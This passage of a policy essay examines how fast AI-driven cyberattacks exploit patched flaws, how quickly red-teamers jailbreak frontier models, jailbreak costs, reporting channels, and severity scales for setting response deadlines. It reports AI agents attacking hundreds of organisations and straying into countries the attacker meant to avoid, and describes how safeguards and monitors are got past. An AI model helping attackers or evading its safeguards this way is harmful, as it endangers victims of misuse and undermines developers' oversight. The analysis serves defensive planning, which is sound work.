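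The agents also broke into organisations in countries that the attacker had meant to avoid, including nine in South Africa and five in Brazil. GreyNoise treats this as a case of agents straying from their instructions. The recovered files suggest that some of these break-ins may have been consistent with the instructions at the time, because the attacker changed the list of countries to avoid partway through the campaign and later repeated the instruction about South Africa and Brazil.

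The agents used a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its models. The attacker ran it inside Codex, an OpenAI program that lets a model edit files and run commands, but used none of OpenAI's models. Safeguards on the leading American models therefore did not affect this campaign.

### When a rumour is enough

Attackers who work from a patch have to wait for its release, but AI agents can sometimes find an exploit without one. In August 2026, agents run by Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist who works on open-source software, found a way to exploit a bug "just by knowing roughly what it was about", he is quoted as saying in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026). He could have used the exploit well before the public patch.

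An attacker who has heard a rumour of a serious bug in a certain part of a program knows where to look and that it's worth continuing, while an agent with no hint has to examine the whole program without knowing whether there is anything to find. Madhavapeddy's result is one expert's account of one bug, and Schneier's summary gives no timings. An attacker who knows the program less well might need a better hint, but a single attacker who can find the bug from a rumour is enough. The developer Simon Willison, whom Schneier also quotes, concludes that the usual embargoes in open-source projects no longer fit this rate of discovery. Each company that learns of a flaw under embargo is another possible source of rumours.

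PHP2Shell tested this less than two months later. The flaws had been under embargo for ten weeks when details began to spread.

| Time (GMT) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Someone tries to exploit the flaws on one of Amazon's decoy systems |
| 20 October | A pseudonymous user posts some of the details on the forum Hacker News |
| 21 October, 02:00 to 08:00 | Several attackers try exploits on Amazon's decoys |
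| 21 October, about 14:00 | PHP's maintainers publish the patches |
| 45 minutes later | Cloudflare has counted tens of thousands of attempts since the announcement |
| Two hours after the patches | The count reaches hundreds of thousands |
| 26 October | CISA adds the flaws to its list of exploited flaws |
| 28 October, 05:14 | An exploit works on one of GreyNoise's decoys for the first time |

The burst of attempts at 02:00 on 21 October fits Madhavapeddy's warning. It came about a day or less after the leak and some 12 hours before the patches. Poireault reports that the exploits differed enough for Amazon's researchers to suspect several attackers. But nobody has shown that these attackers used AI, and some may have had more than a rumour to work from.

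The leak can't explain the attempt on 17 October. That attempt came through a commercial anonymity service, which made Amazon's researchers think a real attacker was behind it, but they don't know how the attacker learned of the flaws. An insider may have talked, or the attacker may have found the flaws independently, with or without AI. Early attempts like this aren't new. AWS's *Amazon discovers APT exploiting Cisco and Citrix zero-days* describes the same decoys catching attacks on a 2025 Citrix flaw before its disclosure.

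Events after the patch are evidence against the most alarming view of AI. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) recorded 209,276 attempts from 414 addresses between 21 and 28 October. Two succeeded, both from the same address, and the first came more than six days after publication. Germany's cybersecurity agency found the flaws harder to exploit than it had expected, according to Constantin. Real break-ins did follow, and Corvin links the attackers behind the 24 compromised firewalls to China. But SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes far fewer successful attacks than the number of attempts suggested.

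Defenders deserve part of the credit, because Japanese banks, French public bodies and the University of Vienna took websites offline until they could patch them, which closes the exploit window but makes the service unavailable. The difficulty of the flaws must also have mattered. PaperCut's flaws let an attacker change the program's settings without logging in, whereas exploiting PHP2Shell required corrupting memory in a controlled way, which is usually less reliable. So attackers can realistically go from patch to working exploit within hours for some flaws, but for others even a week of attempts from hundreds of machines may achieve very little.

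### Choosing targets and running the attack

AI may save attackers the most time in selecting targets. Unit 42, the research team at the security firm Palo Alto Networks, studied a Chinese-speaking attacker who sent instructions to an AI agent through a messaging app. The agent, which also ran on a DeepSeek model, looked for vulnerable systems, collected tools and started attacks by itself. UT Austin's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* quotes Unit 42's estimate that the agent did "hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis in mere minutes". Even if it saved only a tenth of that time, the agent did days of work in minutes.

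The university's headline overstates the agent's role, however. According to Unit 42, the agent found places to attack, but a person carried out the attacks that had a confirmed effect. In the PaperCut campaign, agents did both, and *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes another system that exploited flaws without human input. Those flaws already had patches, so fully automated attacks have been best documented so far against organisations that are slow to update.

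It is less clear that AI makes an attack on any single victim faster. "Breakout time" is the interval between an intruder's first access and their move to another system on the same network. According to TechInformed, CrowdStrike put the average for criminal intruders at 29 minutes in 2025, with a fastest time of 27 seconds. Some of those intruders may have used AI, so these times may not reflect human speed alone. The PaperCut agents took between 5 and 144 minutes to get control of a network at the 12 organisations where they succeeded. Controlling a network is harder than reaching a second machine, so the two measures aren't directly comparable, but the agents' times don't look unusually short beside CrowdStrike's. However, a person working by hand can't attack dozens of organisations at once.

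### What AI caused and what it continued

Much of the speed that people now attribute to AI predates capable agents, as Mandiant's figures up to 2023 show. The PaperCut campaign also used familiar methods, and GreyNoise stresses that ordinary security measures still matter against attackers who use AI.

That is reassuring about the methods but less so about the likely number of victims. The patches had been out for four days, so prompt patching would have stopped this campaign, yet it still compromised 395 organisations. A familiar technique does more damage when attackers can, with almost no effort, try it on everyone who is late with a patch and retry whenever it fails.

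The case for AI as a cause is therefore strongest for the drop in human work that a large campaign needs. It is probably also strong for the surge in disclosures during 2026, because that surge departs so sharply from the earlier trend. The case is weaker for the rise in exploited n-days, which could come from faster exploit-writing, the larger supply of published flaws or both. Google's monthly counts can't separate these causes. A better test would compare how quickly attackers with and without AI exploit the same flaws, but investigators usually can't tell who used AI because attackers rarely leave their files in an open directory.

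If attacks now take this little effort, attackers should eventually start using flaws that weren't worth the trouble before. VulnCheck's data showed no such change up to June 2026. But in August Google counted twice as many zero-days as its monthly average for 2026, and the PaperCut campaign began on August 31, so data from the first half of the year may already be out of date.

The PaperCut campaign gives a rough idea of how little time the developer of a hosted model may have to respond. The attacker used a model whose developer publishes its weights, so a ban from DeepSeek's servers would not have stopped the campaign for long. Someone who gets past the safeguards of a stronger hosted model could presumably work at least as fast on a flaw of similar difficulty. If the developer needs a day to block that jailbreak, it should assume that the attacker already has a working exploit and has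 begun to use it. Blocking the jailbreak would still cut off help with troubleshooting and retries, but the attacker would keep any exploit the model had already written.

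## How quickly jailbreaks are found and reported

Skilled testers have needed a few hours to several days to get past the best safeguards, and some teams have failed after more than a thousand hours. The weakest safeguards fail within minutes. These figures come from red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses before criminals do. They are the closest thing AI has to time-to-exploit data, but they measure how much work a jailbreak takes, not how soon somebody misuses one. Developers also can't respond to a jailbreak until they hear about it, and several large developers offer no reliable way to report one.

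### The red-team record

Safeguards improved a lot during 2025. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests models. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk on its work, reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart, which is probably the same comparison, since 7 hours is 42 times 10 minutes. AISI still broke every system it tested, and the protection was uneven. Safeguards against biological misuse took about five hours to break, while those against other harmful content took only ten minutes.

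According to CNAS, Anthropic's latest defences in January 2026 had withstood over 1,700 hours of red-teaming without a universal jailbreak, although testers found narrower ones. In February AISI developed a stronger method of attack, and in April it found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. CNAS thinks the new method began an era of easier jailbreaks. But the January and April results involve different companies' safeguards, so they don't establish a trend. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the testing firm Trajectory Labs later spent about five days trying AISI's method on very similar safeguards and found no universal jailbreak.

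AISI needed only a few hours to get Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. It took about two more days to extend the jailbreak to agent tasks, in which the model uses tools over many steps. Even then, the model only sometimes carried out several malicious steps, and AISI couldn't reliably get it to complete a whole task before launch. This limit matters because an attack like the PaperCut campaign depends on agents completing long tasks. AISI warned that it had to adapt its methods in a short testing period, so these times shouldn't be compared with its results for other models.

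OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours, and that some worked on long agent tasks. OpenAI worked to block each one before launch, but AISI expects more testing to find similar jailbreaks.

| Safeguards tested | Attackers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's defences, January 2026 | Red-teamers | Over 1,700 hours, 198,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak |
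| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | AISI | Within 6 hours | Universal jailbreak |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | AISI | A few hours | Answers to single cyber questions |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | AISI | About 2 more days | Some steps of agent tasks |
| Similar safeguards on Claude Opus 4.8 | Public bounty | About 1,000 hours, 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each for one task |
| Similar safeguards on Claude Opus 4.8 | 10a Labs | About 20 hours | No jailbreak |
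| GPT-5.6, before its July 2026 launch | AISI | Often hours per round | Universal jailbreak in every round |

Most of the published figures for the models of autumn 2026 show how often jailbreaks succeed, not how many hours it took to find them. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Gray Swan, a company that also holds jailbreaking contests, runs the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. According to the tracker, the chance that a single attempt to get help with biological weapons succeeds is 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

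Those rates understate the risk because attackers can easily make many attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would be more likely than not to succeed at least once within 24 attempts on Astra, or 11 on Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, and a single success is far from a universal jailbreak. Skill or persistence also seems to matter a great deal. In Gray Swan's November contest, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, and only about a quarter of the participants ever succeeded.

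### Expert hours and real misuse

Criminals may need more than a red team's six hours to find a jailbreak after release, because testers often have help that criminals lack. OpenAI let AISI and four private firms read the reasoning of the model that monitors GPT-5.6's conversations, and immediately showed them how its classifiers had labelled each attempt. Outsiders have to guess at this information and may lose an account while trying. Testers also start before launch, and the developer blocks much of what they find, so the released version is harder to jailbreak. Trajectory Labs had an attack that worked on an earlier version of the Fable 5 safeguards, but needed five days to adapt it to the launch version, which gives a rough idea of how long a safeguard update can delay an attacker.

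But criminals have some advantages over testers. Many more of them can work at once, and only one has to succeed and share the result. The thousand hours that Anthropic estimates for its public bounty would take one person about half a working year, but 200 people could work that many hours in a day. They would duplicate much of each other's work, so they wouldn't progress 200 times as fast. Criminals can also do things that the bounty's rules prohibited, such as running automated attacks through Anthropic's programming interface or going back to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Anthropic's own automated attacker could go back, and it completed 5% of its tasks on Fable 5, against 57% on Opus 4.8 with that model's usual safeguards. Anthropic considers the 5% a minor weakness because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses.

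Anthropic expects Fable 5's classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". A developer has little reason to understate how well its product will hold up, so this figure is useful for planning. If such a team starts work on launch day, the developer should be ready for a serious jailbreak within the first week or two. A less capable group may take months or never succeed.

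To misuse a model, an attacker with a working jailbreak still needs a target and a task on which the model offers a real capability gain. For cyberattacks, that may not take long, as the PaperCut campaign showed. A biological weapon would also require laboratory work, so the developer would probably have more time before anyone was harmed.

### What a jailbreak costs

Attackers can also choose which model to attack. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each of the leading hosted models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) describes 1,500 candidate jailbreaks, built mostly from publicly known techniques. A program assembled 1,000 of them at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed the other 500.

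The team wrote or collected 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Running every jailbreak on every request would have cost too much, so the team first tested each one on eight requests per area. Jailbreaks that worked on at least half of those were tested on another 24, and those that again worked on at least half were tested on the full 72. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in an area.

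| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert candidates | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The expert's candidates succeeded about 12 times as often as the random ones on Grok 4.5 and about 26 times as often on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Someone who knows the field could therefore probably find a jailbreak for these two models for much less than the figures in the table.

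*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) overstates one result by describing $58 as enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every area tested. In the full report, a jailbreak only had to be universal in one area to count, and Timm and colleagues found none for Grok 4.5 in biology. They may have overlooked some, because their automated graders missed about a third of the real successes in biology. A jailbreak that worked every time could therefore have scored about 67%, below the 75% needed to pass. But the graders can't have been that strict with every jailbreak, since ten biology jailbreaks passed for the earlier Grok 4.3.

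The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound on the cost of breaking the stronger models, but only for an attacker who uses FAR.AI's tools and tries fixed combinations at random. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adjust to the model's replies, which they expect to work better against strong safeguards. At $500 an hour, $14,000 would pay for 28 hours of an expert's time. AISI often broke GPT-5.6 in less time than that, although it had inside information and was testing before OpenAI's final fixes. The ranking of the models is more reliable than the cost estimates.

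Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, took a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2 and used it unchanged on V4-Pro, a newer open-weight model from DeepSeek. It worked on every harmful request they tried, after about 15 minutes of effort. Two other jailbreaks took them 45 and 150 minutes and worked 99.6% of the time. V4-Pro had refused all of the same requests when they asked directly, so a test without jailbreaks would have made it look safe.

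The V4-Pro jailbreak was public before the model was, so attackers could use it as soon as the model was released. DeepSeek could have tested for it before release just by trying known jailbreaks for its older models on the new one. FAR.AI ran its test on DeepSeek's own servers, where DeepSeek could still add a classifier, but it could not add one to downloaded copies.

A fast response also achieves less when attackers can switch to a less protected model. Blocking a jailbreak of Fable 5 within an hour does little good if the attacker can get equivalent help from Grok 4.5 for $58. Speed matters most when the model can do something harmful that less protected models can't.

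### How developers find out

A developer's own monitoring can be the fastest way to learn of a jailbreak, because it doesn't depend on anyone filing a report. OpenAI scans GPT-5.6's conversations with a quick classifier, which passes anything related to biology or cyberattacks to a slower model that checks it more closely. Accounts flagged enough times may get further automated review, and sometimes human review. On a deliberately difficult test set, the system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cyber ones.

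But the slower model also controls blocking, so a jailbreak that gets past it will often trigger neither a block nor an alarm. The attacker's earlier failures may be easier to notice. Someone who needs dozens of attempts will probably trigger dozens of blocks, and OpenAI also looks for suspicious patterns across conversations. An attacker who copies someone else's finished jailbreak leaves no such record of failed attempts.

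Developers can also search for jailbreaks themselves. Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours to look for universal jailbreaks, and it planned to continue after release. Using the best one OpenAI found, the model solved 10% of a set of cyber tasks with its safeguards on, and none after OpenAI strengthened them. Finding a jailbreak this way is ideal, because the developer can start on a fix before any outsider knows about it.

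OpenAI and Anthropic both pay bounties to outside researchers who find jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers must apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) criticise these agreements for having no end date. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. The agreements also leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness, so one developer could fix a jailbreak promptly while another remains unaware of it.

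Researchers who aren't in a bounty programme can report directly to the developer, as FAR.AI did when it shared the unredacted leaderboard report with the companies before publication. Amazon's findings on Fable 5 also came from outside Anthropic. Direct reports work best for people who already know somebody at the company. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, writes that even his organisation has had to rely on personal contacts to get its findings noticed, and that developers still don't promise to act.

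A public post is the worst way for a developer to learn of a jailbreak, because attackers can read it at the same time. The post may also be wrong. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) said that somebody had bypassed the model's cyber restrictions within days of launch. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic checked a researcher's public examples and concluded that some hadn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information that was already public. The company also searched recent usage and found no sign that anyone had obtained truly dangerous material. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion. But a developer has to check such claims before it knows whether there is anything to fix, and false claims take as much staff time as real ones.

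### When nobody is there to take the report

Most developers don't accept jailbreak reports through their security programmes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave list Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI among those that exclude jailbreaks, even where they accept reports of ordinary software flaws. Both have a stake in this, since Gleave's organisation does jailbreak testing and Barton-Cooper has had a report ignored. But anyone can check the published policies, and the earlier survey of disclosure policies also found frequent exclusions.

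Google argues that a disclosure programme is unsuited to such problems because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". That is true of making a model robust in general, but developers can block a particular jailbreak much sooner, as OpenAI did with the ones AISI reported. Google instead directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and found no way to describe a jailbreak method or to track what happened to a report.

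SpaceXAI gives an email address for reporting problems with its models. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Nine months later FAR.AI found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 by random search. Nobody has shown that his was among them, but the company missed a chance to learn about the problem early.

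Delays in reaching a developer count towards the response time, which starts when an outsider first learns of the problem. If a researcher spends three weeks looking for someone who will read the report, and the developer then blocks the jailbreak in a day, the response time is 22 days. Cutting the repair to an hour would save less than a day. Some researchers may never report what they find, because testing for harmful answers can break a developer's usage rules and legal protections for security research may not cover jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that developers also have a reason to ignore reports, since a written record of a known danger could help someone sue them, but they offer no evidence that any developer has deliberately ignored one.

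In mid-2026, after the US government intervened over Fable 5, Anthropic opened a better channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of that model. Anyone can use it without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers can also tell other affected developers, and can publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't pay for reports made this way, though it has warned that people may sell jailbreaks on the black market if there are no well-paid legitimate channels. Biological and chemical jailbreaks still go through its closed bounty. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference in treatment to outside pressure, since biological and chemical risks are no less severe than cyber risks.

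With a shared channel, researchers would not have to find the right contact at every company. FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool that university researchers released in July 2026, sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC. In principle, one report could then reach every developer whose model has the flaw, but only if those developers agree to take part.

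## How to work out the response time a developer needs

How quickly a developer must respond to a jailbreak depends on how soon attackers start using it, how fast its use spreads and how much harm each use does. Developers can rarely measure these factors in advance, but even rough guesses help, because some of these factors matter far more than others. When misuse is spreading, for instance, a response that takes three times as long can allow more than twenty times as many successful attacks.

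### Adding up the steps

Response time is the sum of six steps. The table gives invented times, in hours, for two developers dealing with the same jailbreak.

| Step | What has to happen | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | News of the jailbreak reaches someone at the company | 6 | 40 |
| Confirmation | Staff reproduce it and judge how serious it is | 3 | 12 |
| Decision | Someone with authority chooses a response | 1 | 6 |
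| Building | Engineers make the fix | 8 | 8 |
| Testing | They check that it works and doesn't block too much else | 4 | 4 |
| Rollout | The fix reaches every user | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | 24 | 72 |

Developer B takes three times as long as Developer A even though its engineers are just as fast. It hears about the jailbreak later, and its staff need more time to confirm the problem and agree on what to do. Halving its engineering time would save Developer B 7 hours, while hearing about the jailbreak as early as Developer A does would save it 34 hours.

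Some steps overlap, so the total response time can be shorter than the sum of the individual steps. For example, engineers can start on a fix while their colleagues are still confirming the report, at the risk of wasting a few hours on a false alarm.

OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of the instruction, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). This figure applies to research runs inside the company, not to the public service, and stopping everything is easier than blocking one jailbreak. But it suggests that when a developer responds by shutting down a model, nearly all of the time goes on learning of the problem and deciding to act.

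Exposure time is the response time minus the time to first misuse, or zero if the fix arrives before any misuse starts. If attackers begin at hour 6, the exposure time is 18 hours for Developer A and 66 hours for Developer B. A developer without a fix can still end the exposure by taking the model offline. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 three days after its release, so anyone else who discovered the Amazon researchers' technique had about three days at most to use it on the public model. Customers then had no access to the model until July.

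### How misuse adds up

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that attackers start at hour 6 with one successful misuse an hour, and that this rate doubles every 12 hours as word of the jailbreak spreads. The total number of successes before the fix is

N = (r × d / ln 2) × (2^(E/d) − 1)

where r is the starting rate, d is the doubling time, E is the exposure time and ln 2 is about 0.693. For Developer A, E/d is 18/12, or 1.5, so the total is 17.3 × 1.83, or about 32 successes. For Developer B, E/d is 5.5 and the total is about 766.

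By hour 72, attackers are succeeding about 45 times an hour. Developer B would prevent about 44 successes by finishing one hour sooner, whereas Developer A would prevent only about 3. As long as misuse keeps growing, the slowest developers gain the most from each hour they save.

The result depends heavily on how fast the jailbreak spreads, which is probably the hardest of these numbers to guess. The next table keeps the same start (one success an hour from hour 6) and changes only the rate of spread.

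| Spread of misuse | 12-hour response | 24-hour response | 72-hour response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 18 | 66 |
| Doubles every 24 hours | 7 | 24 | 198 |
| Doubles every 12 hours | 7 | 32 | 766 |
| Doubles every 6 hours | 9 | 61 | About 17,700 |

A developer that can respond to a jailbreak within 12 hours hardly needs to know how fast it spreads, but one that needs 72 hours does, and may not find out until most of the misuse has happened.

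The largest figure in the table is unrealistically high, because the jailbreak stops spreading once everyone who wants it has it, and account bans slow its use. Successes also differ in value, since someone who gets the same answer fifty times gains little after the first. On the other hand, the formula counts only what attackers obtain before the fix, not any damage they do afterwards with an exploit they have kept.

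### When one success is enough

For some misuse, such as help with a biological weapon, a single success could be a disaster. The chance of any success then matters much more than the total. In the example, attackers can expect their first success by about hour 7, so Developer A and Developer B both respond far too late, and cutting the response time from 72 hours to 24 would achieve almost nothing.

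Few people have both the skill and the intention to misuse a model in this way. Suppose they succeed on average once in every 1,000 hours of exposure. If the successes are independent and the rate is steady, the chance of at least one success is 1 − e^(−E/1000), which is 1.8% for Developer A's 18 hours and 6.4% for Developer B's 66. Responding faster helps here because cutting the exposure time by a given proportion cuts the risk by roughly the same proportion. But the risk adds up over repeated incidents. With ten such jailbreaks in a year, even Developer A would face a 16% chance of disaster. It probably couldn't respond fast enough to make that risk acceptable, so it would have to make these jailbreaks rarer or harder to use.

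Developers also have to guess when misuse will start. The deadline should depend mostly on how early misuse could plausibly begin, rather than on the average, because an early start adds far more harm than a late start avoids. For example, if attackers are equally likely to start at hour 6 or hour 200, the average start is hour 103, but a 72-hour response still has a 50% chance of allowing 766 successes, assuming the 12-hour doubling time.

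### From severity to a deadline

A developer can also run the calculation backwards, deciding how many successes it could tolerate, given the harm each one does, and then working out when the fix must be in place. The numbers below use the same invented starting point, and the last column uses the 12-hour doubling time.

| Successes the developer can tolerate | Deadline if misuse is steady | Deadline if misuse doubles every 12 hours |
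|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,006 hours | 77 hours |
| 100 | 106 hours | 39 hours |
| 10 | 16 hours | 14 hours |
| 1 | 7 hours | 7 hours |

A developer has about six weeks longer to respond to a very mild jailbreak than to a very serious one if misuse is steady, but less than three days longer if misuse is spreading. So a mild jailbreak circulating on social media may need a fix sooner than a more serious one that only a few people know about.

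Developers need a way to rank jailbreaks because there will always be new ones. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof, published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. A company that treated each new jailbreak as an emergency would soon exhaust its staff, and would probably keep tightening its classifiers until they blocked a lot of legitimate work.

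### Anthropic's severity scale

Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale when Fable 5 returned at the start of July 2026. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes it as a way to help companies and governments discuss the risks. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

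Staff rate a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores. The first is capability gain. A jailbreak scores 4, the maximum, if it produces expert-level output or makes experts significantly faster, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. A jailbreak that produces many wrong answers scores lower, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the right ones. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

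Breadth is the number of different targets or types of attack that the jailbreak works on, and a jailbreak that works on only one software flaw scores zero. Ease of weaponization depends on how much effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack once an attacker has it. Discoverability depends on how easily an attacker can get the technique. A public jailbreak gets full marks, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, gets zero.

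The total sets a minimum severity level. Staff can't lower it, but they can raise it, for instance if the model has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software or if no fix will be available soon. Raising the level because a fix is slow makes sense as a measure of danger, but if severity sets the deadline, the jailbreaks that take longest to fix would get the shortest deadlines. A developer could meet such a deadline only with a cruder response, such as blocking a whole category of requests or withdrawing the model.

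The axes correspond fairly well to the quantities in the response-time calculation. Capability gain and breadth affect the harm from each success, while ease of weaponization and discoverability affect how soon misuse starts and how fast it grows. But adding the four scores together hides the difference between harm and speed. A powerful jailbreak known only to one trusted reporter could end up at the same level as a weaker one that anyone can copy from a website, even though the developer probably has time to build a careful fix for the first, while misuse of the second may have started already.

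Discoverability can also change suddenly, as it did when details of PHP2Shell leaked. A developer that set a long deadline because a jailbreak was secret would need to shorten it as soon as the jailbreak became known, and ideally would already have a temporary block ready.

### What developers have promised

Anthropic says it will use the scale to calibrate its response. For the most severe class of jailbreak, it promises to "immediately begin deploying preliminary mitigations upon confirmation of severity". It is also setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock, which should speed up detection, at least for jailbreaks that somebody reports.

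The promise covers only part of the response time. It applies only after confirmation, so a report that goes unread for a week, or that staff argue over for three days, doesn't break it. Anthropic promises to begin the mitigations immediately but doesn't promise to finish them by any particular time. Its example of the worst class is a jailbreak that somebody is already using to devastate power grids or banking systems, so if confirmation requires evidence like that, the exposure will have begun before the promise applies.

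CNAS proposes different axes for the US government. Universality is similar to Anthropic's breadth but also covers jailbreaks that work across unrelated fields. "Unlocks" is how dangerous what the model reveals is, including whether people could get it elsewhere. Diffusion ranges from one sophisticated team that knows the method to a prompt that anyone can find online. Depth is whether the jailbreak works for a single question, a longer conversation or a long task that the model carries out as an agent.

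Depth is worth adding because it affects how much an attacker can do before the fix. AISI took about two days longer to jailbreak Fable 5 for agent tasks than for single answers, so a developer that learned of the shallow jailbreak on the first day might have had time to stop the deeper one. Anthropic's axes partly cover depth under ease of weaponization, where a jailbreak scores higher if the model does more of the work, but a separate score would make it easier to see how much time is left to respond.

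CNAS says higher risk calls for a "stronger, swifter response" and lists options from patching the jailbreak to cutting off public access. It also wants government agencies to receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak and test it on other companies' models before they assess the risk. This would make the assessment more trustworthy than a developer's own, but each step adds to the response time if the developer waits for the result.

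In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include several of the largest AI developers, proposed its own framework for grading jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the framework grades them by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, in the style of CVSS, which scores software flaws from 0 to 10. These criteria are close to three of Anthropic's axes.

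Neither Anthropic nor CNAS gives a response time in hours for any level of severity, and a CVSS-style score doesn't come with a deadline either. Some laws set deadlines for reporting an incident to the authorities, but a developer can meet those without fixing anything. For now developers "set safeguard update timelines unilaterally", as Barton-Cooper and Gleave put it, and often dispute how severe a reported jailbreak is. An agreed severity scale might settle some of those disputes, but it wouldn't let an outsider say that a fix was late.

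### Scoring against the tools attackers already have

The most consequential choice in Anthropic's draft is to measure capability gain against what attackers can already do. Anthropic illustrates this with the example of someone jailbreaking a model to find Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software, made public in December 2021. In two versions of the example, the jailbreak happens that month and Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found the flaw, so the jailbreak is serious. In another version, it happens today, when every scanner detects Log4Shell, and the level drops to CJS-0 even though the model does the same thing.

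This is mostly the right way to set priorities, and it would have made a large difference in June. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could match what the jailbroken Fable 5 did, the jailbreak that kept the model offline for nearly three weeks would score at or near CJS-0. Anthropic has an obvious reason to prefer a scale that rates the jailbreak this low, but anyone with access to the other models can repeat the comparison, which isn't true of most judgements of severity.

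Anthropic counts other, weaker AI models as existing tools, but some of those are cheap to jailbreak, as *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If a competitor's jailbroken model counts, the least protected model on the market sets the baseline for everyone. Two developers whose models share a weakness could each score it at zero because the other's model offers the same help, and neither would have to fix it.

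Developers could avoid this by scoring such a jailbreak twice. They could compare it with everything attackers can get today, including jailbroken models, to judge how urgent the fix is. They could also compare it with what attackers could get if other developers' safeguards were working, to judge whether the weakness needs fixing at all.

The comparison can also miss the value of saved labour, which was AI's main contribution to the PaperCut campaign. If an assessor checks only whether other tools could produce the same exploit, they might score a labour-saving jailbreak zero for capability gain. Scoring stops at zero, so the jailbreak's breadth and ease of use would never count. Anthropic's rubric gives credit for making experts faster, so an assessor can avoid this mistake by comparing how long whole attacks take.

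Finally, the comparison lengthens the confirmation step. Two weeks after the government's order, CNAS still described the severity as contested, and Anthropic published its results 18 days after the order. In the worked example, misuse grows from one success an hour to 45 in less than three days. When a jailbreak looks serious, it would be safer for the developer to assume that the capability gain is real, impose a temporary block, and relax it if other tools turn out to do the same thing.

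### Deadlines in software security

Software security has gone further in setting deadlines for fixing flaws, and it has moved away from basing them on severity alone. The three-day deadline for the most urgent flaws comes from a directive that CISA (2026) issued on 10 June, under which federal agencies must fix the riskiest flaws quickly but can put off the rest. The directive revises two older ones, and CISA cites attackers' use of AI as one reason for urgency. The deadlines depend on four criteria: exposure to outsiders, known attacks, ease of automation and potential damage.

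CyberScoop reports that when a flaw meets all four criteria, the agency must also check whether anyone has already broken in. According to Inside Privacy, the directive binds only federal agencies, but CISA "strongly encourages" others to do something similar.

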